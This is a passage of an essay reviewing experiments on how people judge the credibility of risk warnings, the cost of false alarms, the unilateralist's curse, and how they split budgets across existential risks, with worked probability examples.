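Lewis's other work with Caviola complicates this advice. In a 2023 conference talk, *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola reported that people find a risk estimate less credible when the stated probability is low. The talk is probably an early version of *Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly*, which has the same three authors.

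In the main experiment, 389 policymakers imagined reading a United Nations report on climate change. They rated the credibility of two statements:

- There is a 5 percent chance that global temperature increases by 6.3°F or more.
- There is a 95 percent chance that global temperature increases by 3.8°F or more.

Policymakers found the 5 percent statement less credible. This could have been because 6.3°F sounds extreme, so the researchers also used reversed versions, with a 5 percent chance of 3.8°F or less and a 95 percent chance of 6.3°F or less. A 5 percent chance of at least 6.3°F is practically the same forecast as a 95 percent chance of no more than 6.3°F, but the forecast is easier to believe when it is stated with the higher probability.

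The effect was fairly small among policymakers, and about the same size among 37 judges and 271 lawyers. It was larger among 201 doctors who read a consultant's estimate of how much early exercise shortens hospital stays. The number also affected how likely the doctors were to recommend the exercises, so the effect can change advice as well as beliefs.

Neto and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to judge whether an estimate is credible, so they answer the easier question of whether the event is likely. In an experiment with 799 online participants, the credibility penalty for low probabilities seems to have shrunk when each statement gave two probabilities, such as a 5 percent chance of one temperature rise and a 1 percent chance of a greater one.

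Giving an honest estimate such as "5 percent" protects the person warning of a disaster if it doesn't happen, but it may make the warning easier to dismiss while there is still time to act.

Research by others leaves open whether numbers are better than words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, confirmed that numbers protect a forecaster's credibility better than words when a low-probability forecast proves inaccurate, that is, when the unlikely event happens. Words did better when the forecast proved accurate. A warning of an unlikely disaster that never comes is an accurate low-probability forecast, so this finding gives some reason to doubt the advice to state a number. It does not directly contradict the *Crying wolf* result, because Caviola and colleagues compared stating the likelihood with leaving it out. Collins and Mandel also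 found that numbers convey the probability more clearly, but that words are better at conveying an implied recommendation.

Negative terms such as "unlikely" also suggest less scientific agreement than positive ones such as "a small probability". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) found this in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. Yet the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, recommends terms such as "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes. Someone who wants to give an honest warning and be believed might say that there is a small probability of disaster, give the number, and explain why it justifies action. None of these experiments tested all three together.

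### Should false alarms cost the warner anything?

A simple rule is to warn people when the expected harm of the disaster exceeds the harm of raising the alarm. If the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the alarm, any probability above 1 percent justifies a warning, and people should expect up to 99 false alarms for every real disaster. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, another LessWrong essay, makes this case for tolerating many false alarms.

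One commenter objected that the shepherd and the neighbors have different stakes. Losing the flock may be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as raising the alarm, but only 10 times as bad for the neighbors as running up the hill. If each alarm has a 5 percent chance of being real, the shepherd should raise it, but the neighbors should stay home. After enough false alarms, the neighbors will stop coming, even when there is a wolf. On this view, blame is useful because it makes people who give warnings consider the burden on others.

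False alarms can cause harm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Collienne Becker standing at the edge of her driveway, expecting a wall of water, after the dam siren sounded in Carnation, Washington, one morning in July 2020. PreventionWeb, a site on disaster risk, reports that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington found the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. They also found that including a probability helps, because people are more likely to trust and follow such a warning, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

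A warning can also draw attention away from other problems. Critics fear that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from harms AI already does, such as amplifying prejudice and spreading disinformation. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three large online experiments. Neuroscience News reports that respondents took the present problems particularly seriously, which gives the critics little support.

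The best objection to blaming people for false alarms is that the blame falls on a careful expert who said "5 percent" as well as on a crank who said "certain", although only the crank was mistaken. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Kat Woods advises listeners to ask what the probability was and whether it was high enough to justify precautions. Caviola adds that listeners should favor warners who have expertise, give reasons and admit uncertainty, and notes that doomsday cults do not usually predict a 1 percent chance of the end of the world.

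But a warner who learns that people trust modest numbers can attach "5 percent" to anything, and no single non-event will prove the number wrong. Listeners need a record of many forecasts to tell good judgment from easy caution. If the listener who was undecided between a real 5 percent danger and an imaginary one hears 20 such warnings about separate dangers, and nothing follows any of them, that listener's confidence in the warner should fall to about 26 percent. Weather forecasters build such a record within months, but nobody can build one for human extinction, so listeners have to judge those warnings by the arguments and evidence behind them.

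## Do people decide well about risks that everyone shares?

People often decide badly about shared risks, at least in experiments. When any one person can trigger a risky event, people rely too much on their own judgment and forget what others may know. When they divide money among several dangers, they spread it too evenly. How much these errors matter depends on how many people can act and how large the dangers are, and in some realistic cases they do little harm.

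### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can make something happen, it happens too often, because the most optimistic of them acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think the work is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and, with no selfish motive, mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

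They also give the real example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In their model, each person estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of error below zero. One person working alone will mistake it for a good project about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is:

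1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

That comes to about 50 percent for four people and 97 percent for twenty. As the group grows, the average estimate gets more accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets less accurate.

Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else at the auction valued the item less. The problem also occurs in reverse when any one person can block a project. A treaty that every signatory must ratify will fail too often, because the most pessimistic signatory decides.

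Bostrom and colleagues want people in this position to act alone less often, for instance by pooling their information, voting or deferring to existing rules. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. But if only those able to carry out a project can vote, the vote may favor enthusiasts, because skeptics never bothered to acquire the means.

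### How sure should one player be?

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people succumb to the unilateralist's curse. The researchers ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges took part in scenario studies, and laypeople played economic games. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. In the researchers' real-life example, one team synthesized and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, although other teams might have held back for fear of misuse.

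Kunal Baldava, a student on a Santa Fe Institute course, rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation in 2025. According to Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, the rules are as follows:

- A prize is in box A or box B, with a 50 percent chance of each.
- The group opens box A unless at least one player "imposes" box B.
- Each player privately receives a signal that points to one box and comes with its probability of being right. That probability can be anything from about 50 to 100 percent, and all values are equally likely.
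- Players set a threshold in advance, which is how reliable a signal for B must be before they impose.

Suppose everyone sets the threshold at 75 percent. Half of all signals are at least that reliable, and on average those are wrong one time in eight. So when the prize is in A, each player has a 6.25 percent chance of wrongly imposing B. With n players, the chance that somebody does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0625)^n

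This is 6 percent for one player, 28 percent for five and 72 percent for twenty.

A player can correct for this without talking to anyone. If someone else imposes, the group opens B whatever the player does, so the player's choice matters only when nobody else imposes. The player should therefore assume that nobody else will. If the others are all holding back, they probably don't have strong signals for B, which is evidence for A.

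With two players, the right threshold is two thirds. A player with that threshold holds back 8 times out of 9 when the prize is in A, but only 4 times out of 9 when it is in B. The other player's restraint therefore makes A twice as likely as it would otherwise be. To outweigh this, a signal for B must be at least twice as likely to be right as wrong, which means a reliability of two thirds. For n players, the threshold t solves:

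t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(n − 1) = 1

The first part is the odds in favor of B from the player's own signal, and the second is the effect of the other players' restraint on those odds. The solution is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing their own threshold while the others keep theirs. It is also the best threshold for the group if everyone must use the same one.

| Players | Best threshold | Group opens the right box if all use 75% | Group opens the right box if all use the best threshold |
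|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 64% | 93% |

A threshold of 75 percent is a little too cautious for two players, slightly too bold for five and far too bold for twenty. Twenty players who use it do worse than one player alone, even though they have twenty times as much information.

### What did people do?

Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This led them to impose events too often. But they were also reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people generally fell for the curse. Reluctance to be solely responsible reduced the excess when only a few people could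 impose the event and they knew the stakes were high.

Baldava's simulation suggests why group size matters so much. Its players have an average threshold of about 76 percent when the prize is 1 cent and about 80 percent when it is $1. The threshold rises by less than half a percentage point when the group grows from three players to twenty. Baldava says these settings come from the experimental data, but they are a student's approximations, and the paper itself is the authoritative source on what people did.

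If the settings are roughly right, people are about equally cautious whatever the size of their group. They are more cautious than a group of three needs to be, since its best threshold is 74 percent, and much less cautious than a group of twenty needs to be. This also means that people don't simply act on their own information, because someone who did would impose at anything above 50 percent. However, individual players vary widely around the average, and in a large group the least cautious ones determine the outcome.

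According to Baldava, one of the paper's main suggestions is to limit how many people can impose. If everyone sticks to 75 percent, cutting the group from twenty to five raises its success rate from 64 to 83 percent, but cutting it further to one lowers the rate to 69 percent, because the group loses the others' information. A limit also works even if nobody understands the curse.

### Is the curse a real problem?

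An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, objects that rational people would largely escape the curse. This is true in the box game, where twenty players using the best threshold do very well. Bostrom and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that real people can do the calculation, and the experiments support that doubt. The paper's subtitle on Caviola's website, "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning", fits the objection quite well, since people who reasoned correctly would not have the problem.

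Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that acting alone usually turns out well. It relies partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favor their principle. Mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them.

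Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the wider public. Their best reply is that the curse may have done some good by offsetting an even stronger pressure to conform. Responsibility aversion is one such pressure. Caviola and colleagues found another, the fear of blame among people who have warnings to give.

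The experiments can't settle this second objection because Lewis and colleagues gave everyone the same goal, whereas a whistleblower often thinks the people in charge have the wrong goal. In a box game, it is also clear afterwards who was right. The results give a scientist with a dangerous discovery good reason to ask why nobody else has published it, but they give an employee much weaker reason to keep quiet about an employer's misconduct.

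### Do people spread money well across several dangers?

Some decisions about shared dangers are about budgets. Humanity must survive every extinction risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two catastrophes, which humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4 percent to 9 percent, and another would raise the 40 percent to 80 percent. The second looks far better, but the first saves more:

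9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

The first project multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2.25, and the second only doubles it.

The researchers asked Americans to imagine running an organization to reduce existential risk. Participants divided $100 million among three dangers after reading how likely each disaster was and how much the whole budget would reduce that likelihood. The best division depends on a ratio for each danger, which is the chance of surviving it divided by how much the whole budget would add to that chance. Dangers with lower ratios should get more money.

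Suppose there are only two dangers, with survival chances of 40% and 50%, and the whole $100 million budget would add 20 percentage points to either. An even split gives an overall survival chance of 50% × 60% = 30%. Spending everything on the first danger also gives 30%. The best plan is to spend $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second, which gives 55% × 55% = 30.25%.

Participants departed from the best division in two ways. They spread the money too evenly, scoring 1.03 on a measure that runs from 0 (everything on one danger) to 1.10 (equal shares), when the best divisions averaged 0.83. They also gave humanity's chance of surviving each danger only about a quarter of the weight that the best divisions required, according to a simple formula that Elga and colleagues fitted to the answers. They gave about four fifths of the required weight to how much the money could help.

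In a second experiment, the researchers described the same problems in terms of avoiding disasters rather than suffering them. They also told one group how much the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which removes most of the difficult arithmetic. Neither change improved the answers. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of that group failed a check question, compared with about a third of the others. Altogether, the researchers kept the 2,072 of 3,603 recruits who finished and passed the check, so the errors were not limited to people who misunderstood the task.

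Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labeled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

It is less clear how much these errors would matter in practice. In the two-danger example, an even split lowers the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point. The rule also makes little difference when every danger is unlikely. Suppose two dangers have probabilities of 5 percent and 1 percent, and the same money could take one point off either. Reducing the larger one gives a survival chance of 96% × 99% = 95.04%, and removing the smaller one gives 95% × 100% = 95%. Elga and colleagues used survival chances as low as 1 percent, but the experts in the survey that Coleman and colleagues cite put the chance of extinction this century at 6 percent. With risks that small, the ordinary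 rule of buying the most risk reduction per dollar works almost perfectly.

Spreading money may also be a good habit outside the experiment. Elga and colleagues assumed that every dollar reduces a risk by the same amount, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The first few million dollars spent on a neglected danger usually achieve more than the next few million, which is a reason to spend something on each danger. For most catastrophic risks, planners should also add up the expected deaths instead of multiplying the chances. If humanity would survive two disasters that could each kill millions, preventing the second still matters after the first has happened.

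### Lewis's earlier work on the same arithmetic

Elga and colleagues cite two of Lewis's papers on this kind of decision. *The Worst-First Heuristic* (2023), which Lewis wrote with Daniel Feiler and Ron Adner, is about "conjunctive risk", the risk in a project that fails if any part of it fails. The heuristic is to deal first with the part most likely to fail. This is right if every part can improve by the same number of percentage points, because an equal gain is a larger proportional increase in a low chance of success. It can lead to the wrong choice when some parts are harder to improve. Suppose a project has two parts, one with a 20 percent chance of success that can gain 2 points and another with a 50 percent chance that can gain 20. Improving the weaker part gives the project a 22% × 50% = 11% chance of success, while improving the stronger part gives it a 20% × 70% = 14% chance.

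*Prospective Outcome Bias*, the 2020 article with Simmons, describes a habit with the opposite effect. People who will judge their spending by its result have a reason to spend when success is already likely, because they will probably feel the money was well spent. Raising the chance of achieving a single goal from 80 to 90 percent is worth as much as raising it from 10 to 20 percent. But when several goals must all be achieved, the second improvement is worth far more, because it doubles the overall chance of success while the first raises it by only an eighth.

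Participants in Elga and colleagues' experiment leaned slightly toward the worst dangers, which fits the worst-first habit, but less than they should have. The experiment was not designed to test whether the opposite habit weakened this tendency.

### Can one person make a difference?

Many shared problems, such as air pollution, need many people to act. When too few do, economists usually blame selfishness. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* that misjudgment also plays a part. In nine experiments, people often thought an action was worthwhile for a large group but not for one person, even when the ratio of costs to benefits was the same. The researchers call this the collective action bias. They found it in adults and children, in elected policymakers' judgments of policy, and in how lawyers and judges interpreted a lawsuit over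 climate policy.

*Does One Person Make a Difference?*, a preprint that is very probably a later version of the paper, reports 13 experiments with 8,402 participants and calls the pattern a "many-one effect". For example, people might think that cleaner air justifies the inconvenience of walking to work instead of driving if 10,000 people do it, but not if one person does. The preprint proposes that people compare the benefit with the size of the whole problem, which makes one person's contribution seem negligible. They are less likely to compare the personal sacrifice with anything so large.

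In several of the experiments, participants favored the group even though each additional person achieved less than the one before, so one person acting alone would get the best return. These scenarios address a possible objection, that a large group may achieve something individuals can't, such as changing a social norm.

The effect also appeared when participants decided how other people should spend real bonus payments. Having people decide about others' money removes selfishness as a factor, which suits the researchers' purpose, but it doesn't show how much the bias affects what people do with their own money. Its influence there may be small compared with that of self-interest.

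### Small stakes and known probabilities

Elga and colleagues paid every participant $3 regardless of how well they divided the imaginary $100 million, so participants had no financial reason to answer carefully. Players of the box game did have one, because they could win real money, but the larger prize was only $1. In Baldava's version, raising the prize from 1 cent to $1 raised the average threshold by about 4 points. Higher stakes may therefore make people more careful, but we can't infer from a $1 prize how a laboratory director would treat a risk to millions of lives. The professionals in Lewis and colleagues' scenario studies considered higher stakes, but the scenarios were hypothetical.

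Unlike real scientists, players also know exactly how reliable their signals are and that other players' errors are independent of theirs. A scientist who overestimates the reliability of a private judgment will act too readily, and one who doesn't know how many others could act can't calculate the right threshold. But scientists who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the curse weaker than the model suggests, because twenty people who make the same mistakes are little more likely than one person to produce a wrong action.

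The standard of good judgment also depends partly on what the researchers chose to assume. The equilibrium assumes that everyone else plays well, but if four other players impose at 75 percent, the fifth should wait for 89 percent instead of 82. The game also treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If wrongly opening B did nine times as much harm as wrongly opening A, even a lone player should open B only on a signal that is at least 90 percent reliable. Wrongly publishing a method for making a virus may be that much worse than wrongly withholding it, so people who look cautious in the game could still be reckless in a laboratory.

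Records of real decisions would help, but they are incomplete, and the gaps are hard to fill. The horsepox team published its work, so people can debate that decision. If other researchers made a similar discovery and kept it to themselves, there is no record of it, so nobody can work out how often scientists withhold such findings.
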